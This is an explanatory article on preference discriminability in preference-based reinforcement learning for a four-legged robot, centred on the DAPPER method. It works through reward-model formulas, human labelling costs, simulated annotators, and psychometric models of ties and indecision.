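# Preference discriminability: how easily a person can judge which of two robot trajectories is closer to the ideal

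## Teaching a robot by asking which of two motions is better

Preference discriminability measures how easily a person can judge which of two robot motions is closer to the behaviour they want. It matters in preference-based reinforcement learning, a way of training a robot in which a person compares pairs of its motions and software infers from the answers what the person wants.

A question might show a reference video at the top of a screen, in which a four-legged robot walks with its body level and 45 cm above the ground. Two more videos of the same robot play below it. In the left one, the robot walks level but a little too high, at 53 cm. In the right one, it crouches at 29 cm with its body tilted by 8 degrees. The person can press "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide", and here the left video is the obvious choice. If the right video instead showed the robot walking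 level at 37 cm, both robots would be 8 cm off, one too high and the other too low. The person could easily see that the videos differ but would have no reason to prefer either one.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, built this screen for an experiment with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The heights and tilts above are among those they trained it to show. The *state* is what the robot's controller can observe at a given moment, and an *action* is what the controller does in response. In *DAPPER* the controller acts 50 times a second, and each action sets target positions for the joints. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run or clip, and a *segment* is a short stretch cut from a longer run. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks the action in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores behaviour step by step, and reinforcement learning adjusts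 the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. A *query* is one question to a person about which of two trajectories is better.

Engineers usually write a robot's reward by hand. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this often goes wrong because success is hard to define formally in many tasks, and a learning system may find behaviour that scores well without doing what was intended. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues compared a hand-written reward for a drone's looping manoeuvre with the choices of a human annotator. Excluding ties, the reward gave the annotator's chosen clip the higher score 60.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the reward, which has no term for the overall look of a loop. That is plausible,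 but with only one annotator it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the annotator's own inconsistency.

The other obvious way to teach a robot is to demonstrate the motion, but few people can show a four-legged robot how to trot. Saying which of two trots looks better is much easier.

### The training loop

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, and treat it as one branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods that later became well known through language models. Most robotics work now builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Details vary between systems, but the training loop has four steps.

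1. The current policy controls the robot, usually in simulation, and the software records the resulting trajectories.
2. The software selects pairs of clips and shows them to a person, who answers each query. *DAPPER* asks ten queries a round.
3. The software fits a *reward model* to all the answers collected so far. This is a neural network that takes in behaviour and puts out a score, and fitting means adjusting it until its scores reproduce the person's choices.
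4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible. The new policy then supplies the clips for the next round.

People have to keep comparing new motions throughout training, because when a reward model is fitted to clumsy early behaviour, its training data contains no examples of the behaviour that comes later. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true goal, and policies that maximised this partial reward could behave bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

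### From an answer to a reward

People in this loop never give a score. They say "left" or "right", and the reward model has to turn those choices into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $R_A$ be the reward model's total score for clip A, summed over every step of the clip, and $R_B$ the total for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

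$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The second form shows that the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If the reward model gives the left clip a total of 5 and the right clip a total of 3, it predicts that the person will choose the left clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 1/1.135 \approx 0.88$, or 88%. Scores of 105 and 103 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

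The fitting itself uses a cross-entropy loss, which is a penalty for having given a low probability to what the person in fact chose. Write $y = 1$ if the person preferred A and $y = 0$ if they preferred B. The loss for one answer is

$$L = -\left[\, y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

and the software adjusts the reward model to make the sum of these losses over all answers as small as it can. In the example, an answer of "left" costs 0.13 and an answer of "right" costs 2.13. The penalty for a confident prediction that turns out wrong is thus some seventeen times the penalty for the same prediction when it turns out right, and a surprising answer moves the scores a good deal.

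Under the formula, a person becomes almost infallible once the difference in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed instead that one answer in ten is chosen at random. This lowers the 88% to about 84% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the difference.

### Why answers are the scarce input

Participants in the *DAPPER* experiment took about 7 seconds to answer each query. In each round, ten answers take about 70 seconds and training the policy takes 12 to 13 minutes. The training can run overnight unattended, but a person has to be there, paying attention, in every round. Kadokawa and colleagues say that a satisfactory policy still needs hundreds of queries, even with a method they designed to reduce that number and with at most six features of the motion to learn. At ten queries a round, 300 queries would mean 35 minutes of answering, spread over thirty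 rounds and nearly seven hours.

Earlier figures are of the same order of magnitude. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched clips of 1 to 2 seconds and answered in 3 to 5 seconds. With 700 answers, simulated robots performed nearly as well as when they were trained on the true reward. The researchers themselves gave 900 answers in under an hour, which taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. Atari games took 5,500 answers. The researchers estimated that one game required about $25 of computing and about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. For the drone, Merk and colleagues collected 1,000 labels, and training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

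The number of queries is only a rough measure of a person's effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that time per query is also part of the volume of feedback. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods per minute of human effort. Comparing two clips took longer than giving the simpler "sparse labels" it was tested against, but after 20 minutes every method based on preferences was well ahead. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reduces the time per label by having annotators judge the same pair of videos on several separate qualities.

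Many researchers avoid the burden of asking people by using an oracle, a program that knows the true reward and answers in the person's place. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences does this. It is reasonable when the aim is to compare algorithms over thousands of queries, and Kadokawa and colleagues also use a simulated annotator for most of their experiments. But unlike a person, a simple oracle can rank two clips whose rewards differ only in the sixth decimal place. Experiments with such an oracle can therefore measure how many queries a method uses, but not how many of them a person would have been unable to answer.

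### When nobody can decide

In the second pair from the opening, one robot is 8 cm too high and the other 8 cm too low. The person watches both videos and presses "Can't decide". *DAPPER* labels this answer 0.5 and trains the reward model only on answers labelled 0 or 1, so the reward model learns nothing from those seven seconds about what the person prefers. *DAPPER* does use these answers to train a second model, which predicts which pairs people will be able to decide. Merk and colleagues discarded and replaced each pair that drew the answer "I can't tell", so they needed 1,064 comparisons to collect 1,000 labels.

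That loss is modest, but it can be much larger. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a simulated walking figure and let them skip unclear pairs. When an established method chose the pairs, people stated a preference on only about 53% of them. At that rate, with 7 seconds per query, each usable label would take about 13 seconds.

Some pairs that a person can't decide between are still useful for training. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors separate buttons for two kinds of indecision: "tie" if the clips looked about equally good, and "can't tell" if they could not make out what was going on. For a task that involved keeping a pendulum upright, the instructions warned of many ties where the pendulum had fallen over and many "can't tells" where it had swung off the side of the screen. The software dropped the "can't tells" but kept the ties, with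 half the label on each clip, which amounts to $y = 0.5$ in the loss above. The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. In the researchers' experience, ties carried significant information as long as they were not too common.

The drone annotator labeled 76 pairs as ties and discarded another 64, so neither clip was named as better in 140 of the 1,064 comparisons, or 13%. Some other systems allow ties but have no separate option for pairs that are too hard to judge. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* lets annotators mark two videos as equivalent, and *MAPL* (2026), which uses an AI model to compare trajectories, allows the answer "equally preferable". *DAPPER* has a single third button for both ties and pairs the viewer can't judge. This keeps the screen simple, but the software cannot distinguish the two cases,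 so the cautious choice is to leave those answers out of the reward model.

The worst case is a guess, when a person presses "Left is better" for two equally good motions because they feel obliged to choose or see a difference that isn't there. The loss treats this answer exactly like a confident one, so the reward model moves the two scores apart when they should be equal. Such errors would partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but less so over a few hundred. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that some close pairs draw a wrong preference instead of "Can't decide", and skipping those questions would have been better.

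Two queries can take the same time to answer but differ greatly in value, depending on whether the person can tell which motion is closer to the ideal. This was already known in 2017, as the "tie" and "can't tell" buttons from that year show. In May 2025, Kadokawa and colleagues at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan and ETH Zurich introduced the name "preference discriminability" and proposed treating it as a quantity that a training method can estimate and raise. *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* listed the paper, *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2026), on April 17, 2026.

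Other terms are also in use. Mu and colleagues, writing in the same year, call hard pairs "ambiguous queries" and the share of pairs that people can answer the "query clarity ratio". They attribute the difficulty to clips that are too similar, which is a common cause, especially when each new policy is a small adjustment of the last and moves much like it. But the robots at 37 cm and 53 cm look very different and are still hard to rank, because they miss the target by the same amount. For this reason, *DAPPER* measures the difference between the two motions' distances to the ideal.

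## How preference discriminability is defined and calculated

Preference discriminability is how easily a person can judge which of two robot trajectories is closer to the ideal. This ease cannot be measured directly from a video of a walking robot, so Kadokawa and colleagues calculate a proxy for it. They compute each trajectory's distance to the ideal and subtract one distance from the other.

### The distance and the gap

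A *feature* is a number that describes one aspect of a motion. Kadokawa and colleagues use up to six. Two describe posture (the body's height and angle of incline), and four describe gait (the length of a foot's contact cycle and three phase differences). Each phase difference is the delay between the front-left foot's contact with the ground and another foot's contact, as a percentage of the cycle. The ideal is a list of target values, one per feature. For a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, the target delay is 0% for the rear-right foot and 50% for the other two. The posture task from the opening example uses only height and incline, with targets of 45 cm and 0 degrees.

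The software averages each feature over the whole trajectory and rescales the average so that the feature's range runs from 0 to 1. Height ranges from 25 to 65 cm, so 45 cm becomes 0.5 and 53 cm becomes 0.7. Incline ranges from -10 to 10 degrees, so a level body becomes 0.5 and a tilt of 8 degrees becomes 0.9. Without rescaling, an error of 8 cm would count the same as an error of 8 degrees, even though the first is 20% of its feature's range and the second is 40%.

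Let $f_k(\tau)$ be the rescaled value of feature $k$ for trajectory $\tau$, let $f_k^*$ be its target, and let $n$ be the number of features. The *distance to the ideal* is

$$d_{\text{pref}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left| f_k(\tau) - f_k^* \right|$$

This is the sum of the errors, regardless of their direction, divided by the square root of the number of features. The subscript is a little misleading, because a lower $d_{\text{pref}}$ means a better trajectory. The *gap* between trajectories A and B is the absolute difference between their distances:

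$$d_{\text{disc}}(\tau_A, \tau_B) = \left| d_{\text{pref}}(\tau_A) - d_{\text{pref}}(\tau_B) \right|$$

Suppose robot A walks level at 53 cm, and robot B walks at 61 cm with a tilt of 8 degrees.

| Robot | Height error | Incline error | Sum of errors | Distance to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (53 cm, 0 degrees) | 8/40 = 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2/√2 = 0.141 |
| B (61 cm, 8 degrees) | 16/40 = 0.4 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8/√2 = 0.566 |

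The gap is 0.6/√2, or 0.424. In the easy pair from the opening example, the worse robot crouched at 29 cm instead of standing at 61 cm. Both heights are 16 cm from the target, so that pair has the same gap.

Kadokawa and colleagues count a policy as successful once its distance falls below 0.02. For a perfectly level robot, this means a height within 1.1 cm of the target. The distance in the posture task is largest when height and tilt are each at an end of their range, for example at 25 cm with a tilt of 10 degrees. Both errors are then 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.707, so no gap in this task can be larger than 0.707.

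Averaging height and tilt can hide unsteady movement. A robot that bounces between 37 and 53 cm as it walks can average exactly 45 cm, which gives it a height error of zero. A body that rocks evenly from side to side could likewise count as level. Under the formula, such a robot would tie with one that walks perfectly smoothly, although most viewers would presumably prefer the smooth one. Adding up the error at every step would avoid this. The problem may be small in the posture task, because each policy learns to hold a fixed height and tilt, but it would matter for any task where the person also wants steadiness.

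### How the simulated annotator answers

The *simulated annotator* that Kadokawa and colleagues use in most of their experiments is a program that knows the target features. For each query it does the following:

1. It calculates both trajectories' distances to the ideal, and from them the gap.
2. If the gap is above a fixed threshold, it prefers the trajectory with the smaller distance and labels the query 0 or 1 accordingly.
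3. Otherwise it labels the query 0.5, the equivalent of "Can't decide".

The researchers set the threshold at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and call these settings "Small", "Medium" and "Large". They chose the values after a test with five people. Robots A and B have a gap of 0.424, so they get a preference at all three thresholds. Two level robots, one at the ideal height of 45 cm and the other at 29 cm, have a gap of 0.283, so they get a preference only at "Small".

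At a threshold of zero, the simulated annotator becomes the oracle described earlier, which can rank any two trajectories that differ at all. At a threshold above 0.707, it could never answer a posture query. Kadokawa and colleagues tried a wide range of thresholds and found that even their own method stopped learning when the threshold was too high, because the annotator answered too few queries.

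The program is more realistic than the oracle, but its cutoff is sharper than a person's. With the threshold at 0.3, it always chooses correctly when the gap is 0.301 and never gives a preference when the gap is 0.299. People become unsure gradually and sometimes choose wrongly. The sharp cutoff makes experiments easier to interpret, because any shortage of usable answers must come from the pairs a method selects, not from random mistakes in the labels.

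The formula covers only the listed features. If one robot drifted sideways or dragged a leg, a person would probably notice and might choose the other for that reason, but the gap would stay the same. Kadokawa and colleagues limit this problem by training every policy under constraints. The robot has to walk forward at 1 m/s, give or take 0.2, with almost no sideways movement or turning and without bumping its body or legs into anything. It may break each constraint for at most ten steps in a run. As a result, two videos differ mostly in the listed features.

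### Looking different and being easy to rank

The formula quantifies the earlier point that two robots can look very different and still be hard to rank. Level robots at 29 cm and 61 cm both have a distance of 0.283, so their gap is 0. Level robots at 45 cm and 53 cm look much more alike, but their gap is 0.141, so a person can more easily judge which is better.

Mu, Luan and colleagues call a similar obstacle the "indistinguishability of segments" in *S-EPOA*, and how different two trajectories look does limit the gap. Let the *visible difference* between two trajectories be the distance formula applied to the pair, with the second trajectory in place of the ideal. This is only a rough measure of what a person sees. By the triangle inequality, the gap can never be larger than the visible difference, just as two towns 10 km apart cannot differ by more than 10 km in their distance from a third.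 Two trajectories that look alike are therefore always hard to rank, but how easily a person can rank two that look different depends on where the ideal lies.

| Pair of level robots | Visible difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cm and 53 cm | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 29 cm and 45 cm | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| 37 cm and 61 cm | 0.424 | 0.141 |
| 29 cm and 61 cm | 0.566 | 0 |

Software can calculate the visible difference without any information about the person, but the gap depends on the person's ideal, which in real use the software is meant to estimate.

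### An older idea: the ideal point

In 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the unfolding model, which describes preferences as distances from an ideal. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* states that a person whose ideal is the point $y$ prefers $x_i$ to $x_j$ if and only if $|y - x_i| < |y - x_j|$. Bennett and Hays extended the model from a line to several dimensions in 1960, and researchers in marketing and voting theory also used it.

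The name comes from folding a line. If you mark the heights 29, 37, 45, 53 and 61 cm on a strip of paper and fold it at a person's ideal, say 47 cm, the marks run outward from the fold in that person's order of preference: 45, 53, 37, 61, 29. Coombs did the reverse, "unfolding" people's rankings to recover the common scale and each person's place on it.

Rankings can show that an ideal-point model is wrong. Five heights can be ranked in 120 orders, but if people judge only by closeness to an ideal height, only eight of these orders can occur without ties, wherever the ideal lies. Someone who ranks 29 cm first and 61 cm second must be judging by something else.

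Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, distinguish this kind of model from one in which more of a feature is always better, or always worse. With an ideal point, too much of a feature can be as bad as too little. This fits body height well, but it would not suit a feature such as energy use, where less is nearly always better, unless the ideal were placed at the very end of the range. Massimino and Davenport also describe preferences geometrically. When a person prefers one of two items, their ideal must lie on that item's side of the boundary halfway between the two. For the robots at 29 and 61 cm, the boundary is at 45 cm. A person with an ideal of exactly 45 cm cannot choose, while a person with an ideal of 50 cm would choose the taller robot.

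The main novelty in *DAPPER* is therefore not the distance itself but the use of the difference between two distances to predict whether a person can answer at all. Even this has a close relative. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) models the probability that a person with ideal $w$ chooses item $p$ over item $q$ as

$$P(p \text{ chosen over } q) = f\!\left(k_{pq}\left(\|w - q\|^2 - \|w - p\|^2\right)\right)$$

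where $f$ turns a number into a probability and $k_{pq}$ sets how noisy the choice is for that pair. This formula subtracts *squared* distances, and the squares make a difference. A level robot at 45 cm against one at 53 cm, and one at 53 cm against one at 61 cm, are both pairs with a gap of 0.141. In centimetres, the squared distances differ by 64 in the first case (8² - 0²) and by 192 in the second (16² - 8²). If the noise is the same for both pairs, the choice between 53 and 61 cm should be the more predictable one.

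*Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* (Carroll and De Soete, 1991) reviews a model that may explain this. In the model, a person's ideal point "wanders", falling at a slightly different place around its average each time they compare two options. Suppose the average is 45 cm. For the person to choose the 53 cm robot over the 45 cm one, their ideal has to shift by more than 4 cm, past 49 cm. For them to choose 61 cm over 53 cm, it has to shift by more than 12 cm, past 57 cm, which should happen far less often. The gap is the same for both pairs, which implies they are equally easy. In the *DAPPER* experiment, a reference video keeps the ideal in view, so the ideal should vary less than it would if people had to imagine a good walk. Without such a video, pairs near the ideal may be harder than the gap suggests.

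### The gap and the difference in return

The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula in the previous section predicts a person's choice from the difference between two returns. The gap between two trajectories' distances to the ideal looks very similar to that difference. If every trajectory's return were the negative of its distance to the ideal, the gap would be the absolute difference in return.

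The two quantities still behave differently in practice. The gap has a fixed scale because the features run from 0 to 1, but a reward model's scale depends on how it is fitted to people's answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula used the plain distances as returns, it would predict only a 60% probability that a person picks robot A over robot B, although A is clearly better. Multiplying the distances by ten would raise the prediction to nearly 99%. A return also depends on the length of a clip because it is summed over the steps, while the distance uses an average. When the gap is 0, the simulated annotator declines to pick, whereas a Bradley-Terry prediction of 50% describes someone who picks a side at random.

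*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* models human preferences using regret instead of return. Regret is how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. The paper argues that existing methods often wrongly treat trajectories as if an optimal policy had produced them. Distance to the ideal, like regret, is zero for perfect behaviour. When two clips start from the same situation, the best possible return is the same for both, so the difference in regret equals the difference in return. These differences are no longer equal when one robot starts from a worse position, for example already off balance. The *DAPPER* formula does not adjust for the starting position, so a robot that recovers well from a stumble still gets a poor score for its average posture.

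Carroll and De Soete raise an objection that applies to both gaps and returns. In both cases, each option gets a single score, and only the difference between scores affects the choice. In their example, someone is indifferent between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco, but would certainly take Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. If only the difference in scores mattered, this person would be equally certain to take Hawaii plus one dollar over Acapulco, which is absurd because a dollar hardly affects the choice between two different holidays.

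Two comparisons with the same gap may not be equally hard to judge. Suppose a person compares a robot standing at 33 cm with a level body against each of two others, one at 29 cm with a level body and one at 37 cm with a tilt of 4 degrees. The formula gives both comparisons a gap of 0.071. With the 29 cm robot, only height differs, so the person just has to see which robot stands taller. With the tilted robot, the person has to decide how much tilt they would accept for 4 cm of height, which is probably harder. A better measure would also account for whether one trajectory is at least as good as the other on every feature.

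### Equal weights

The formula weights every feature equally, though a person may not. For example, a level robot at 29 cm has a height error of 0.4 and no incline error, while a robot at 37 cm with a tilt of 4 degrees has an error of 0.2 on each feature. Both total 0.4, so the gap is 0 and the simulated annotator can't decide between them.

Someone who cares mainly about height would easily choose the second robot, because its height is off by 8 cm and the first robot's is off by 16 cm. The gap would be 0.141 if height counted three times as much as incline (weights of 1.5 and 0.5, which keep the total at 2), and 0.283 if only height counted. Someone who cares mainly about a level body would find the query just as easy but would choose the first robot.

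The robots would still tie if the target height were 55 cm instead of 45, with both sums rising to 0.65. The formula adds the errors, so being 8 cm closer in height always offsets 4 degrees more tilt, as long as both robots are below the target height. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance squares the errors before adding them. With the 45 cm target, it would rate the robot with two small errors as closer to the ideal than the robot with one large error, at 0.283 against 0.4. Whether people dislike one large fault more than two small ones is an empirical question, and choosing between these formulas amounts to guessing the answer.

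The range chosen for each feature also affects how much that feature counts. Height spans 40 cm and incline spans 20 degrees, so 2 cm of height counts as much as 1 degree of incline. If the engineers had allowed tilts from -20 to 20 degrees, the same 8-degree tilt would be an error of 0.2, and the gap between robots A and B would fall from 0.424 to 0.283. The videos would be the same, but the pair would clear only the "Small" threshold instead of the "Large" one.

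Participants in the human experiment were told to consider both features but could decide how much each one mattered. Some of the disagreement between their answers and the formula may therefore come from different weights rather than from difficulty seeing which trajectory was better. The formula's equal weights are less of a problem when the simulated annotator is used to compare training methods, because the same annotator provides the answers for every method. The reward model can also learn unequal weights from a person who has them, since it learns from that person's answers.

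The weights can also be learned. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) point out that most work on ideal points assumes Euclidean distance, which cannot capture interactions between features. They use only paired comparisons to estimate a person's ideal jointly with how that person measures distance. They use a Mahalanobis distance, which can give some features more weight than others and account for interactions between two features. For a robot, it could express that a tilt matters more when the body is also too high.

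This flexibility requires more queries, because a Mahalanobis distance for $d$ features has on the order of $d^2$ unknown numbers, while the ideal has $d$. According to *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024), many people can share the work of answering these queries if they measure distance in the same way and differ only in their ideals. With $K$ people, each has to answer a number of queries proportional to $d + d^2/K$. For six features, this expression is 42 for one person and 7.8 for each of twenty people (the true numbers of queries would be some multiple of these). Sharing would not help with the problem above, though, if one person cares about height and another about tilt.

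### More features make every gap smaller

Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps the distance from growing too fast as features are added. If each of $n$ features has the same error $e$, the errors add up to $ne$ and the distance is $\sqrt{n}\,e$, the same as the Euclidean distance. But when two trajectories differ in only one feature, the division shrinks the gap between their distances. For example, if one trajectory is perfect and the other is off only in a feature whose ideal lies in the middle of its range, that feature's error is at most 0.5, so the gap is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$.

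| Number of features | Largest gap from one such feature | Thresholds it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.204 | 0.2, barely |

These limits follow from the definition. They mean that at "Large", the simulated annotator cannot choose between a perfect robot and one that stays level but crouches at 25 cm, which is 20 cm too low. A person with the reference video on the same screen could probably tell which is better easily.

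The effect is stronger in the task that Kadokawa and colleagues call "Normal", which has six features and a threshold of 0.3. Suppose one robot has a perfect trot and another differs only in its front-right foot, which lands with the front-left one instead of half a cycle later, so that three feet hit the ground at once and the fourth lands alone. The second gait is very unusual, but the gap is 0.204, which is below the threshold, so the simulated annotator can't decide between them.

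Some features allow larger errors because their ideals are not in the middle of their ranges. The target height in this task is 55 cm, so a robot at 25 cm has an error of 0.75 and a gap of 0.306 from the perfect one, just enough for an answer. The rear-right foot has a target delay of 0%, at the end of its range, which allows an error of up to 1 and a gap of up to 0.408. However, landing 5% of a cycle early is the same as landing 95% late, so unless the software treats the scale as a circle, a tiny timing error would count as nearly the worst possible. The limit for the length of the gait cycle can't be calculated because the published target of 0.5 seconds lies outside the published range of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and one of these numbers is presumably a misprint.

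There is some reason for the formula to give each single difference less weight when there are more features, since a viewer who has to watch six things at once may well overlook a difference in one of them. Kadokawa and colleagues also expect people to find a wider range of pairs indistinguishable when there are more features, and suggest that this would correspond to a higher threshold. But raising the threshold as well could count the same difficulty twice. The human experiment used only two features, so there is no evidence yet that the square root is the right correction for four or six. Until there is, a threshold of 0.3 in the six-feature task shouldn't be taken to describe the same judge as 0.3 in the posture task.

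### Three quantities under one name

In their paper, Kadokawa and colleagues use "preference discriminability" for three different quantities, which can make their results confusing to read.

| Quantity | What it belongs to | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A pair of trajectories, given a known ideal | The pair is easier to rank |
| Threshold | The simulated annotator | The judge is less discerning and answers fewer queries |
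| Discriminator's probability | A pair of trajectories, without a known ideal | The software expects the person to be able to decide |

The paper uses the symbol $d_{\text{disc}}$ for both the gap and the threshold, although a large gap makes a query easy and the "Large" threshold setting makes the whole experiment hard. So in the paper's explanation of harder queries, "increased preference discriminability" means a higher threshold, not more distinct trajectories.

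The discriminator, the second model mentioned earlier, learns from people's past answers to predict which pairs they will be able to decide. Its output is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with a gap. For example, the gap between robots A and B is 0.424, which is high for a posture task and above every threshold, but a probability of 0.424 for the same pair would mean that the person probably can't decide.

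## How people's answers change with the size of the gap

As the gap between two trajectories shrinks, a person may pick the worse one more often, or may stop picking and answer "can't decide". Wrong picks harm the reward model more than "can't decide" answers do. Psychologists and statisticians have modeled both responses and mixtures of the two.

### Answers that become coin flips

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgement in 1927. In this model, a person's impression of an option varies a little each time they look at it. Each impression of robot A is a random draw from a bell curve around A's average, the same holds for robot B, and the person picks whichever robot makes the better impression at that moment. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two averages, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. The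 probability of picking A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person picks A 84% of the time when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, 69% of the time when it is half of $\sigma$, and 50% of the time when it is zero.

The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve in place of $\Phi$ but behaves in much the same way. To apply it to robots, we need to convert the gap into a difference in score. If the difference in score is ten times the gap, as in an earlier example, the person picks the better robot 99% of the time at a gap of 0.424, 94% at 0.283 and 80% at 0.141. They always answer, however small the gap, so a "Can't decide" button would be pointless and low discriminability would only make the labels noisier.

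### Answers that stop

By contrast, the simulated annotator described in the previous section never picks the worse robot, but it gives no preference when the gap is at or below its threshold.

Under this rule, an annotator may be unable to decide between the first and second of three robots, or between the second and third, but still prefer the first to the third. Economists and psychologists have known about this odd consequence since the 1950s. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. Robot P is perfect, walking level at 45 cm. Robot Q walks level at 56.3 cm, which puts it 0.2 from the ideal. Robot R walks at the same height as Q but with a tilt of 5.7 degrees, which puts it 0.4 from the ideal. The annotator can't decide between P and Q or between Q and R, because each gap is 0.2. But the gap between P and R is 0.4, so the annotator prefers P.

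Indifference is therefore not transitive. A person who can't rank P and Q, or Q and R, may still be able to rank P and R. Theories of preference usually assumed that indifference was transitive, but Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption because people can't perceive differences in utility perfectly. The resulting ordering, in which scores within a fixed margin of each other can't be ranked, is called a semiorder.

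The safer reading of "can't decide" is that the two trajectories' distances from the ideal differ by no more than the person's threshold, so a training method should not treat it as "equally good". Software that treated both undecided answers as exact ties would push P's score towards Q's and Q's towards R's. This would also push P's and R's scores together, although the person can tell P and R apart.

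The same logic makes it possible to rank a pair, P and Q, that the person can't rank directly. Suppose the annotator prefers P to R but can't decide between Q and R. If the threshold is fixed, P must be closer to the ideal than Q. A real person's answers vary near the threshold, so the software would need more than two comparisons.

Luce's theory also allows the just noticeable difference to depend on how good the options are. The simulated annotator uses the same threshold for every pair, so two robots at distances of 0 and 0.25 from the ideal are as hard to rank as two at 0.4 and 0.65. A person might spot a small flaw in a nearly perfect walk more easily than an extra flaw in a poor one. The wandering-ideal model from the previous section implies the reverse, so it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall with distance from the ideal.

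### Models with a third answer

Several old extensions of these models account for people both making mistakes and declining to answer. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces them to Glenn and David, who added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960. Rao and Kupper added one to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967, and Davidson published a different extension in 1970.

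Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind the two later models. Rao and Kupper argued that a judge declares a tie when the difference they observe is below a "threshold of sensory perception". The observed difference includes random noise, so the same pair can fall below the threshold on one viewing and above it on the next. The sharp cutoff becomes a gradual slope. If $s$ is the difference in score in A's favour, the model gives

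$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-s}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{s}}$$

and whatever probability remains goes to a tie. With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the formula is plain Bradley-Terry.

Davidson wanted ties without disturbing the odds between the two options. His model gives each of the three answers a weight, and the probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all three:

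| Answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| A is better | $e^{R_A}$ |
| B is better | $e^{R_B}$ |
| Tie | $\delta\sqrt{e^{R_A}e^{R_B}}$ |

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores, and the tie parameter $\delta$ sets how common ties are. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out, the probability of a tie is highest when the scores are equal, and it is then $\delta/(2+\delta)$. If a person can't decide on 60% of pairs with no gap, then $\delta/(2+\delta) = 0.6$, which gives $\delta = 3$. The other 40% of answers split evenly between the two robots. (Chen and colleagues write the tie weight with $2\nu$ in place of $\delta$, so the same person has $\nu = 1.5$ in their notation. In Rao and Kupper's model, the same person has $\theta = 4$.)

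When the gap rises to 0.283, the difference in score is 2.83, still ten times the gap. Only that difference matters, so we can set the scores at 1.414 and -1.414. The weights are 4.11 for the better robot, 0.24 for the worse one and 3 for a tie, which add up to about 7.36. So the person picks the better robot 56% of the time, picks the worse one 3% of the time and can't decide 41% of the time. The table compares the models at five gaps.

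| Gap | Bradley-Terry: picks the better robot | Threshold of 0.3: can't decide | Rao-Kupper: can't decide | Davidson: can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better robot) | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.141 | 80% | 100% | 44% | 54% |
| 0.283 | 94% | 100% | 18% | 41% |
| 0.424 | 99% | 0% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.566 | 99.7% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

As the gap grows, the probability of a tie falls more slowly in Davidson's model than in Rao and Kupper's, if both use the same exchange rate. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* describes Davidson's model as "gated", meaning that it can be split into a step that determines whether the person decides and a step that determines which option they pick. When the person decides, their pick follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Rao and Kupper's model can't be split this way at any exchange rate, because one threshold affects both whether the person decides and which option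 they pick.

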